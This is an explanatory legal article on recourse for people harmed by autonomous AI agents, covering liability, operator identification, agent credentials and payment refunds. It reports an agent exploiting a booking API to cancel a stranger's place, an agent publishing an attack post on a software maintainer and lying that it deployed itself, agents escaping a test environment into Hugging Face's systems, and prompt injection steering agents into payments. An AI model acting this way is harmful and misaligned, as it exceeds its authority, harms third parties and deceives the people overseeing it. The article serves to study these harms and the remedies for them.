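# How a person harmed by an autonomous AI agent can get recourse

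## What does recourse against an AI agent mean?

Recourse against an AI agent means getting its harmful act stopped, corrected, reversed or compensated. An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model, plans several steps towards a goal and uses tools that change things outside itself. It might book a table, pay an invoice, turn down a job applicant or delete a database. Nobody can sue the software, so a harmed person has to find a person or company legally responsible for what it did. Most of the rules for doing so are older than AI agents and come from contract law, the law of civil wrongs, and statutes on matters such as consumer protection and discrimination.

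On 10 August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, ABC News, reported a small example. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, used OpenClaw, a program that lets people message an AI model through WhatsApp and have it carry out tasks online. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, made by the AI company Anthropic. Bird asked the agent to book his gym classes, and it found a way to reserve them months beyond the system's normal limit. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a coming class. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the booking software's application programming interface (API), which receives requests from other programs, did not properly check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the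 person at the head of the queue, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it told him it couldn't add the person back.

So the other gym member lost first place on a waiting list, and with it the best chance of a spot in the class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the member was bumped from the class itself, but the fuller accounts agree on the waiting list. Neither Information Age nor Sigmalive mentions any loss of money or says whether anyone told the member what had happened.

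The response mostly concerned the security flaw. Bird had the agent write a report on it and send it to the software supplier, according to one account, or to the gym's owners, according to the other. The day after the ABC story, Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued a statement (ASD, 2026) that treated the case as an instance of "specification gaming", in which an agent reaches its goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. It also advised people to review and approve what their agents do. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the events to 30 April, months before the statement. The details warrant some caution because they rest largely on Bird's own account. He works in the AI business, which drew sceptical comments online, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode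 and declined to talk to the BBC.

### What makes a program an agent

A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent, as Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, explains, can work remotely and often without supervision, using resources such as internet access and the user's personal information. Beyond that there is no agreed definition. Between March and May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than twenty people from legal practice, universities, government and industry to discuss who should pay when agents cause harm. The resulting discussion paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), picks out the features that matter for liability:

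- Autonomy is the amount that happens between the instruction and the outcome without a human. A person may approve each step, or see only the result.
- Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks, choosing among ways to do them, and trying something else when the first attempt fails.
- Action means calling tools, usually ordinary pieces of code, that search the web, update a database or run a program.

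Agents can act, unlike generative AI that only produces text or images. A human usually reads that output and then acts on it, and the law has long dealt with human acts. If Bird had asked a chatbot how to climb a waiting list and then sent the cancellation himself, the act would clearly have been his. Instead, he asked for a better place and the software supplied the method.

The word "agent" also has an older legal sense. A legal agent is a person or company, such as an estate agent, with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. An AI agent is not a legal agent, even if it does work similar to an estate agent's.

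### Who stands behind the agent

Several parties usually contribute to what an agent does. IMDA's group sorted them into the roles below, which it offered as archetypes, not legal definitions. One company can fill several roles. The last column applies them to the gym case.

| Role | Part in the chain | What it controls | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model | Training, safety tests and limits on output, but not how others use the model | Anthropic |
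| Tool provider | Supplies tools that agents can call | How a tool works and who has access, but not when an agent calls it | Unknown |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform for building agents | Terms of use, security, what the platform hosts | Unknown |
| System provider | Builds the agent from a model and tools and offers it to others | Choice of tools, standing instructions, approval steps | Roughly, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger |
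| Deployer | An organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes | Permissions, human oversight, the tasks it gives the agent | None |
| User | An individual who instructs the agent | Instructions, monitoring, approvals | Bird |
| Third party | Suffers the effects | Very little | The displaced member, the gym, its software supplier |

The labels are not standard. The AI Incident Database lists Bird as a "deployer". IMDA's group considered that label for a private individual in an invented case but kept her as a user. It noted that the EU's AI Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer. An arrangement like Bird's is even harder to label, because someone who sets up OpenClaw at home and connects it to a model is doing some of a system provider's work.

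When many parties contribute to a harm, each can blame another. Steinberger told Information Age that any harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could have done the same, and that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools without strong guardrails, and the gym's system for having no checks on cancelling other people's bookings. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio attributed the incident to a combination of the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the broken authorisation. All three may be right, but a claimant still has to choose whom to sue.

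A harmed person cannot sue the agent itself because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and appear in court as a party. Human beings have this capacity, and the law also gives it to companies. Software has no legal duties to breach, and even if a court gave judgment against Bird's agent, the agent would have no bank account to collect from.

IMDA's group therefore asked when the law can "look through" the agent to the person or company behind it. This is fairly easy when the agent did as instructed, because people and companies remain responsible for what they do through software. The law firm Mallesons expects that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for their agents' acts and omissions. It is harder when an agent departs from its instructions, or follows them in a way nobody had in mind, because no human intended the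 specific act. Bird's request falls between these cases, because moving up a waiting list always means passing someone, but he says he never meant to cancel anybody's place.

### Three positions, and why contract separates them

A harmed person's legal options depend a good deal on how they came into contact with the agent, mainly because of contract law. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Ordinarily, only the parties who made it can enforce it or have obligations under it, a rule lawyers call privity. Statutes in England and Singapore let the parties give enforceable rights to an outsider, but a company that sells an agent has little reason to give strangers such rights.

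A harmed *user* has a contract with the company that supplied the agent, usually its terms of use. Users also know that an agent was involved, and they can often see at least part of what it did. But the terms may disclaim the company's responsibility. Members of IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would do this, for instance by warning that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, and leave the individual at the end with all the risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and consumer legislation limit some disclaimers, but the group left for further study how far those limits apply to agents.

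A *customer or applicant* deals with a company through an agent, such as software that handles refund requests or screens CVs. This person at least knows the company's name. A customer may also have a contract with it. A job applicant normally doesn't, but laws against discrimination in hiring bind an employer whether people or software screen the applications. IMDA's group made the same point about consumer and data protection law, which mostly concerns outcomes, whatever technology produced them.

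That leaves the *third party*, who neither used the agent nor had a contract with those who run it. IMDA's group thought such people unlikely to have a contractual remedy, so they would have to rely on tort law and any statutes that apply. The displaced gym member was a third party to Bird, Steinberger and Anthropic. But the member presumably had a contract with the gym, and might have had a complaint under it because the gym's booking system let one customer cancel another's place. A person can therefore be in a stronger position against a business that never ran the agent than against the people behind it.

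### What a stranger can claim

Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Its main branch is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote, meaning that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss. Most of these elements are hard to apply to AI agents. IMDA's group found difficulties with elements ranging from duty to remoteness in an imagined case where an AI personal assistant hacks a cloud provider while trying to sign its user up for a class.

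Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that ended in 1868, water from a new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although nobody had proved him careless. Some in the Singapore group saw a useful analogy between escaping water and an agent that strays from its task, but others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. The claimant must still prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm and, in a claim over a product, that the product had a defect. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that, under current law, American judges who regard AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. A stranger will therefore probably have to argue that the defendant was careless.

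Recourse also depends on the kind of loss. Negligence law is reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The standard English example is *Spartan Steel*, a 1972 Court of Appeal case in which workmen digging up a road cut the power to a steelworks. The company recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on it. It got nothing for the further batches it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. The usual justification is that one careless act could otherwise make someone liable to an unlimited number of people.

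The rule has exceptions, notably where the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, and Singapore's courts apply a single test of duty to every kind of loss. Even so, the rule disadvantages people harmed by AI agents, because today's agents work mainly on accounts, bookings and records, and the damage they do is often purely financial.

### From harm to remedy

For the law to help, a harmed person has to learn that an agent acted, find out who is responsible for it, show what happened and obtain a remedy. These steps overlap in practice, and a person with a good claim can fail at any of them.

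*Learning that an agent acted.* The gym member would have seen a name missing from a list, with no way to tell from the list whether an agent, a receptionist or a software fault had removed it. The public heard about the cancellation more than three months later, from the user's own account.

*Finding who is responsible.* Even a member who suspected an agent would have had to trace an entry in the gym's records to a person. Agent identifiers, which are checkable labels that link an agent to whoever is responsible for it, could shorten that search.

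*Showing what happened.* In a civil case, the claimant must normally persuade the court that their version of events is more likely than not. IMDA's group disagreed about how hard this would be in cases involving agents. Some members thought the courts could manage, as they have with other complicated technology. Others thought agents would be far more difficult, since the facts may lie in training data, proprietary code and the interaction of several companies' products. A court does not always need that evidence. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from the event without seeing the underlying data. In the gym case, the best evidence was probably the agent's own message describing what it had done to the person in first place, and that message was on Bird's side of the conversation.

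*Obtaining a remedy.* Until the class began, someone at the gym could presumably have put the gym member's name back at the top of the list, without proof of negligence and without knowing that an agent was involved. Afterwards, the member could only seek compensation, and a lost chance at a pilates class is probably worth less than a lawyer's letter would cost.

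## How can a victim find out whose agent it was?

In February 2026 an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Anyone could see which account had posted it, but the agent's operator (the person or company running it) took six days to come forward, and then did so anonymously.

According to Willison (2026), the dispute began when an account named crabby-rathbun offered matplotlib a minor speed improvement on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Shambaugh closed the submission on Tuesday 10 February, because the project wants a human involved in every new contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, then researched him and wrote a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI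 Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the episode to 11 February.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), a series of blog posts, describes the search for the agent's owner. GitHub's activity log showed the agent's account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. That pattern suggested software running without constant human control, but it didn't identify the owner. The agent's comments didn't help either, since in one of them it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent, the kind in the gym case, to check whether this one was theirs. Whoever claimed it was to post a unique key on one of its accounts, which would prove control of the account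 without revealing a name.

The operator who eventually wrote to Shambaugh described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it did. The operator guided it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up, but nobody outside can check this. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

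Shambaugh had few realistic remedies while he waited. He could answer in public, and he spent hours doing so that same day. He could complain to GitHub, or the project could ban the account. The agent published an apology but left the attack online, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The false quotations were much easier to put right because Ars Technica was a known publisher with a reputation to protect, and it retracted the article within days.

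After the operator got in touch, Shambaugh asked them to shut down the agent, and the account soon went inactive. So even anonymous contact can be enough to stop an agent. But to award compensation, a court needs a defendant it can identify and reach.

The operator also came forward in a much larger case. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. A hobbyist with a throwaway email address has much less reason to come forward than a company with OpenAI's profile.

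### Disclosing the machine and disclosing the owner

Disclosing that a person is dealing with an AI is a separate duty from disclosing who is responsible for it, and most of the law so far concerns the first. MJ Rathbun's profile and website identified it as an agent, but Shambaugh still had nobody to pursue.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems, including open-source ones, so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but hobbyists are not deployers under the Act. Article 50 does not require an agent to give its operator's name, and it does not help people like the displaced gym member, who never interacted with the agent.

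American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't cover an attack on a software maintainer. Utah requires a business's AI to disclose what it is when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine requires notice where a reasonable consumer could mistake a chatbot for a human. These laws protect customers, who usually know which business they are dealing with.

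Most duties to disclose an agent's *owner* come from older laws on commerce. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and the British regulations that implemented it require businesses offering online services to publish their name, address and email. These rules cover a shop whose agent mishandles a refund, but not someone running an agent at home for fun. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance.

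The most concrete American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, or S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. In late July it was before the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would require large online platforms to let users' agents in. *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary of the draft from Warner's office, describes what would be required in return. There would be a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and agents would have to make clear to outside websites that they have valid authorisation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers of agents would register, certify that they meet duties of care and loyalty, and lose their registration if they broke those duties. A victim could not use the registry to find the user behind a particular agent. The bill also assumes that consumers get agents from a company and that those agents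 come in through a dedicated interface, so it does not fit an agent that someone sets up at home and that clicks through a website in an ordinary browser.

China has gone further towards giving agents identities. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are only to "explore" registration platforms with digital identities and searchable information about an agent's developer, deployment method and certifications. National standards followed in June, and *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes their aim as a unified identity framework for all agents. By late July, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*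 (蔡, 2026), the authorities had issued more than 2,000 unique, traceable identity codes to agents in key industries. The standards are guidance and are not binding by themselves. The codes will also be of limited use to a victim bringing a private claim if only a regulator or another company's software can look them up.

### How an agent could carry an identity

An AI agent has no face or number plate, so any identifying information has to be sent with its messages. The idea of giving each running agent an identifier dates to 2024, when Alan Chan and colleagues proposed it in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compared it to a crash investigation, in which investigators need to know which particular Boeing 747 crashed as well as facts about the model. The identifier would attach to one *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and lead to further information, such as whom to contact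 to shut it down.

Knowing which software an agent runs does little to help a victim identify the particular instance that caused the harm, because thousands of people may run the same version of OpenClaw. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers were still working through this distinction between software and instance at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Identification is harder still when agents create subagents. A website may receive a request from a subagent that existed for a few seconds, and will need some record of the agent that started it.

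An identifier on its own is just a label, which anyone can copy. Most proposals therefore rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software can use the public key to check that a message came from someone holding the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. The IETF's Web Bot Auth work applies this to visits to websites:

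1. The company running the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a known address on its own web domain.
2. The agent signs each request to a website and includes a pointer to that address, along with the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the website knows which domain vouches for the agent, and can keep a record of that.

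A victim who obtains that record learns a domain name, which for a commercial agent will normally lead to a company. The company's records may then show which customer was using the agent at the time, but the signature doesn't show that the customer had authorised the act.

Delegation credentials are meant to fill that gap. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed building them on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital record identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation record, links them and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A website can check all three records before acting on a request.

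Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how existing standards could be used. The paper focused mainly on how organisations manage agents in their own systems, rather than on how an outsider could trace one. S. 5051 would widen NIST's task to finding open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration and delegated authority, and developing them where none exist. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing agents' identities.

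Very few agents currently identify themselves in a way that anyone can check. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a report by the security company Arkose Labs, which found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate. Arkose sells protection against unwanted bots and made the classification itself, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but even a large error would leave most agents unidentified.

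### A credential for the gym agent

Suppose the agent that cancelled a stranger's place at the Melbourne gym had carried a delegation credential. The credential below is invented, but its fields follow the general pattern of the proposals.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An identity company | Vouches for the record |
| Agent provider | The company offering the agent | Receives complaints, can suspend the agent |
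| Agent identifier | agent-7f3c | Picks out one running agent |
| User | u-5519 | Stands in for a legal name that only the issuer holds |
| Permission | Book and cancel this user's own classes | Limits the authority |
| Validity | 30 April, 09:00 to 18:00 | Limits the time |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Lets the gym check who signed a request |
| Status address | A web address | Shows whether the user has withdrawn permission |
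| Issuer's signature | A long number | Exposes any alteration |

The gym's booking software could check the credential in a fraction of a second. It would verify the issuer's signature, make sure the permission was still valid, and confirm that the agent had signed the request with the matching key. A well-designed system would then compare the request with the permission and refuse it, because the permission doesn't cover cancelling somebody else's class. A less well-designed system might allow the cancellation but store the credential with it.

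The displaced member would see none of this and would have to complain to the gym. If the staff were willing, they could find agent-7f3c in the booking record and name the agent's provider that same day. The provider could then suspend the agent before anyone knew that u-5519 was Andrew Bird.

The issuer would normally release the user's legal name later, and only with the user's consent or under a court order, if it had the name at all. If it had checked a passport, the victim would get the name. If it had checked only that the user could open an email account, the victim would get an email address and have to start again with the email company. A signature can therefore be valid even when the user is anonymous. A credential's usefulness to a victim depends on the identity check behind it. That check is the slowest and most expensive part of the scheme, and the part that companies competing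 for users have the least reason to insist on.

### Asking a court for the name

Without credentials, the usual route is a court order, such as a subpoena (a legally binding demand for evidence), against a company that holds some of the identifying information. In a March 2026 interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he would have to subpoena GitHub, trace the account to an email address, and subpoena Google, after which he might find the person.

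In the United States, the claimant normally sues "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to seek evidence early. GitHub might hold an email address and the internet addresses used to log in. The email company or internet provider might then supply a name. Federal law generally stops such companies from giving the *contents* of messages to a private litigant, but it lets them disclose who holds an account. Companies delete logs after a while, so a victim should ask them early to preserve the data. MJ Rathbun's operator also used models from several AI companies, which presumably had billing details, but Shambaugh could hardly have known which ones to ask until the operator told him.

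American courts are cautious about these orders because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court held that the claimant must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue, and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in anonymity. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's supreme court required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge rejects claims too weak for trial. Many states follow a version of one of these tests.

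Shambaugh would probably have failed either test, since an unmasking order needs a plausible legal claim. On his blog he called the post defamatory, but he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. In a stronger case, an operator who says that the agent wrote the post unprompted would have a weaker argument that unmasking would expose their own speech.

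In England the equivalent is a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case in which a company knew that importers were infringing its patent but not who they were. The House of Lords ordered the customs authority, which had the names, to disclose them. Someone who becomes mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to help the victim identify the wrongdoer. The applicant must show an arguable wrong and a real need for the information, and usually pays the costs of the company that provides it. Since 2022 English procedure has made it easier to bring these applications against companies abroad, which matters when the records are in California. Singapore's courts grant similar orders.

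In English defamation law, a victim can also get a post removed without learning who posted it. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence when somebody else posted the statement, but it can lose that defence if the victim cannot identify the poster and the website mishandles a formal complaint. Under the complaint procedure, the poster has a few days to give the website a name and postal address or accept removal. If the poster doesn't reply, as would probably happen with an agent left running unattended, the website removes the post.

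These orders suit serious losses, because each step takes legal work and the last one may reveal only a false name or a shared internet connection. The time limit for suing also keeps running while the victim seeks them. For defamation, that limit is one year in England and in many American states.

### Objections to identifying agents

Agents that people run themselves are the hardest to identify. Shambaugh pointed out to Weiss that OpenClaw is open source and can use open models, so no central company can impose rules on someone determined to misuse it. A law requiring identifiers would reach commercial services but not hobbyists, who are also the least likely to come forward.

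Even so, an agent needs other people's services to do much harm. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account, and the gym agent needed a booking system. Those services can refuse important requests from agents without credentials, whatever model is behind them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends roughly this, with the rule "No signature, no entry" for agents that declare themselves. Loosemore concedes that the main weakness is that an agent working through a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. For those cases he relies on spending caps, fresh confirmations and ways to undo an action, which all work without knowing who or what is acting. If Arkose's figure is anywhere near right, a service that refused every unidentified agent today would also turn away nearly all the legitimate ones. Refusal makes sense for payments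 and cancellations, but it would do little about a blog post on a site the operator controls.

Forgery is easier to solve. Signatures make it hard to copy another agent's identity, and short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen key. Neither helps if the issuer accepts false names. A signature can also point to the wrong person, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions can use its genuine credential. The victim would then find the agent's owner, who may also be a victim of the attack. That is still more than Shambaugh had, but a court should treat the owner's name as a lead, not as proof of fault.

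Privacy is the objection that should most shape the design. Flanagan accepts that working out liability is perhaps the best reason to identify agents, but she worries about what else the identifiers would reveal. In her example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record linking all that agent's requests to one person would expose far more than a list of websites visited. She points out that a service can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Some people, such as whistleblowers, also have good reasons to publish anonymously, and a rule that put a legal name on every agent would affect them as well as harassers.

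The best answer is to separate the identifier from the user's legal name. A user could have a different pseudonym for each service, so that a gym and an airline, for example, could not link their records. The issuer of the pseudonyms would keep the legal name and release it only when a judge was satisfied that there was a real claim. However, users would have to trust the issuer, and its database would be an attractive target for thieves and governments. The victim of a small harm could complain about an agent by its pseudonym, but would seldom find it worth going to a judge to learn whose it was.

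## Can a wrong payment, purchase or decision be reversed without going to court?

Often, a bank, shop, employer or website can reverse a wrong payment, purchase or decision in its own systems, sometimes without anyone finding out whose agent was involved. The harmed person usually knows which of them to contact. People whose own money was spent by mistake have the most options. Third parties have fewer, and these mostly lead to a corrected record or a review of the decision, rarely to money.

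| Route | Who can use it | Deadline | What it yields | Open to third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of an unauthorised bank or debit card payment, US | Account holder | Two business days to limit the loss to $50 after a card theft; 60 days from the statement in general | Refund, less any share the customer must bear | Only if the money left their own account |
| The same, EU and UK | Account holder | Promptly, and within 13 months | Refund, normally by the next business day | Only if the money left their own account |
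| Credit card dispute, US | Cardholder | 60 days from the statement | Credit to the account | Only if it was their card |
| Chargeback | Cardholder, through the bank | Often about 120 days | Refund at the seller's expense | Only if it was their card |
| Electronic-error rule, most US states | Individual who made a mistake with a seller's automated system | Promptly after noticing | Release from the purchase | No |
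| Cancellation of an online purchase, EU and UK | Consumer who bought | Usually 14 days | Refund | No |
| Human review of an automated decision, EU and UK | Person the decision is about | None fixed; the organisation normally has a month to reply | A new decision, possibly the same one | Yes |
| Explanation under the EU's AI Act | Person affected by certain high-risk uses of AI | None fixed, but the right may not apply before December 2027 | Reasons | Yes |
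| Correction or takedown | Usually the person concerned | None fixed | A corrected record or a removed post | Yes |
| Complaint to a regulator | Anyone | Varies | Perhaps an investigation, seldom a refund | Yes |

### When is a payment unauthorised?

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the person who made it with a card, code or other way into the account, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

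Customers are well protected when a payment does count as unauthorised. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains that there is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorised one. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card, according to the official interpretation by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If it decides there was no error, it must tell the customer in writing that they can ask for the documents it relied on, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations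 E and Z*.

A user who gives card details to an agent is in a much worse position than someone who leaves a PIN lying around, because the user handed over access on purpose. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that the law presumes such a payment to be authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The CFPB's commentary already treats a relative who borrows a card and overspends the same way. The user probably can't avoid this result by arguing that software isn't a "person" and so the card was never furnished to one. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment, and if the company behind the agent counts as the person, the user furnished the card to that company.

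The right to a refund is less clear when a fraudster hijacks the agent. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* state that a consumer who is tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details has *not* furnished an access device. So if a fake shop gets a card number from an agent and uses it, the cardholder has a good argument for a refund. If hidden text on the shop's page instead gets the agent to make the payment itself, the bank can argue that the customer willingly connected the agent to the account, and the customer can argue that a fraudster was really behind the payment. The FAQ answer dates from 2021 and addresses the tricking of people, not software.

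A different US rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards and caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. However, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct makes someone appear to have permission, and Goodwin thinks it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limits. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

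A cardholder may also be able to get a chargeback, in which their bank takes the money back from the seller's bank under the rules of a card network such as Visa. The networks generally promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, which is more protection than the law requires. The other usual grounds include goods that never arrived or did not match their description. A poor choice by the cardholder's agent is not a traditional ground. In an interview with Fintech News Singapore, Adeline Kim, who runs Visa's business in the region, said agents' purchases should stay within the existing dispute and chargeback system.

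A business that lets an agent pay its suppliers has much less protection. Goodwin explains that, for commercial payment orders and all wire transfers, state law lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

### Consent in the EU and the UK

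Under PSD2, the EU's current payment directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. The UK's rules are based on the same directive. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer unless it can show that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must also prove that it checked the customer's identity properly.

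*When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) describes when British customers can get a refund for a payment involving an AI agent. Customers usually consent to a payment when they enter a PIN or use a fingerprint, even if an AI chose the goods and filled the basket. Someone who approves the payment without reading the total has therefore usually consented to it. If the law required such a check and the bank skipped it, the bank generally has to refund the money. A refund may be harder to get when the agent can pass the check by itself. Coyle cites a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free complaints body, that if a customer gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN, the payments that person makes may count as authorised. An agent with a saved card and access to the user's text messages is in a rather similar position.

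Whether a payment can be reversed may depend on whether the bank knew about the user's limits. If the bank recorded that an agent could pay only one airline, up to a certain sum, a larger payment falls outside the recorded consent. If the user typed the limit into a chat with the agent, the bank saw only valid credentials. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. New payment protocols try to make authorisation easier to prove. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' transactions before money changes hands, describes one of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as tying a user's permission to actions with set limits.

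Britain also requires banks to refund some people who authorised a payment because a fraudster deceived them. According to Freshfields (2026), the sending bank must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. Freshfields suggests regulators could treat fraud involving agents similarly. Coyle is more doubtful, since the scheme assumes the fraudster deceived a human. If the fraudster deceived only the agent, the payment might count as authorised but not qualify for a refund.

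Lawmakers have not settled this. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) discusses a July 2026 UK government consultation on consent and liability for payments by agents. The EU is replacing its payment services directive, PSD2, but in April 2026 The Fine Print expected the new rules to apply only from some time in 2027 or 2028 (*It's... PSD3 Time! Well, Almost*).

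A third party cannot use any of these routes to recover a loss that did not pass through their account. But if an agent charges a third party's card, that person has a better case than the agent's user, because they never gave anyone the card.

### A $900 ticket on a $200 limit

Suppose a user in Chicago gives an agent her card details and tells it to spend at most $200 on a flight to Denver. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900.

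Her best remedy is to cancel the ticket within 24 hours, which doesn't depend on payment law. US rules have long required airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without charge for 24 hours, if they book directly and at least a week before departure. Most big airlines offer the free cancellation. If she reads the confirmation email that evening and cancels, she can probably get the whole $900 back without having to explain why the agent bought the ticket.

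If she reads it three days later, the type of card matters. With a debit card, the bank can say that she gave the agent her card, so the payment was authorised. She then bears the full $900, though she has the ticket. With a credit card, she can argue that she authorised only $200. If the card company accepts this, she loses at most $50. But the airline saw a working card and no sign of a limit, so the card company may well find that the agent had apparent authority. She could also say that she never accepted the ticket, but that argument is weak because the airline supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

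Suppose her bank had issued the agent a separate card number with a $200 limit. The payment should have failed. If it went through anyway, she has a much stronger complaint, because the limit is in the bank's own records.

In London, the user would normally bear the cost if she had approved the full amount in her banking app. If the agent paid without a legally required approval, she could ask the bank for a refund.

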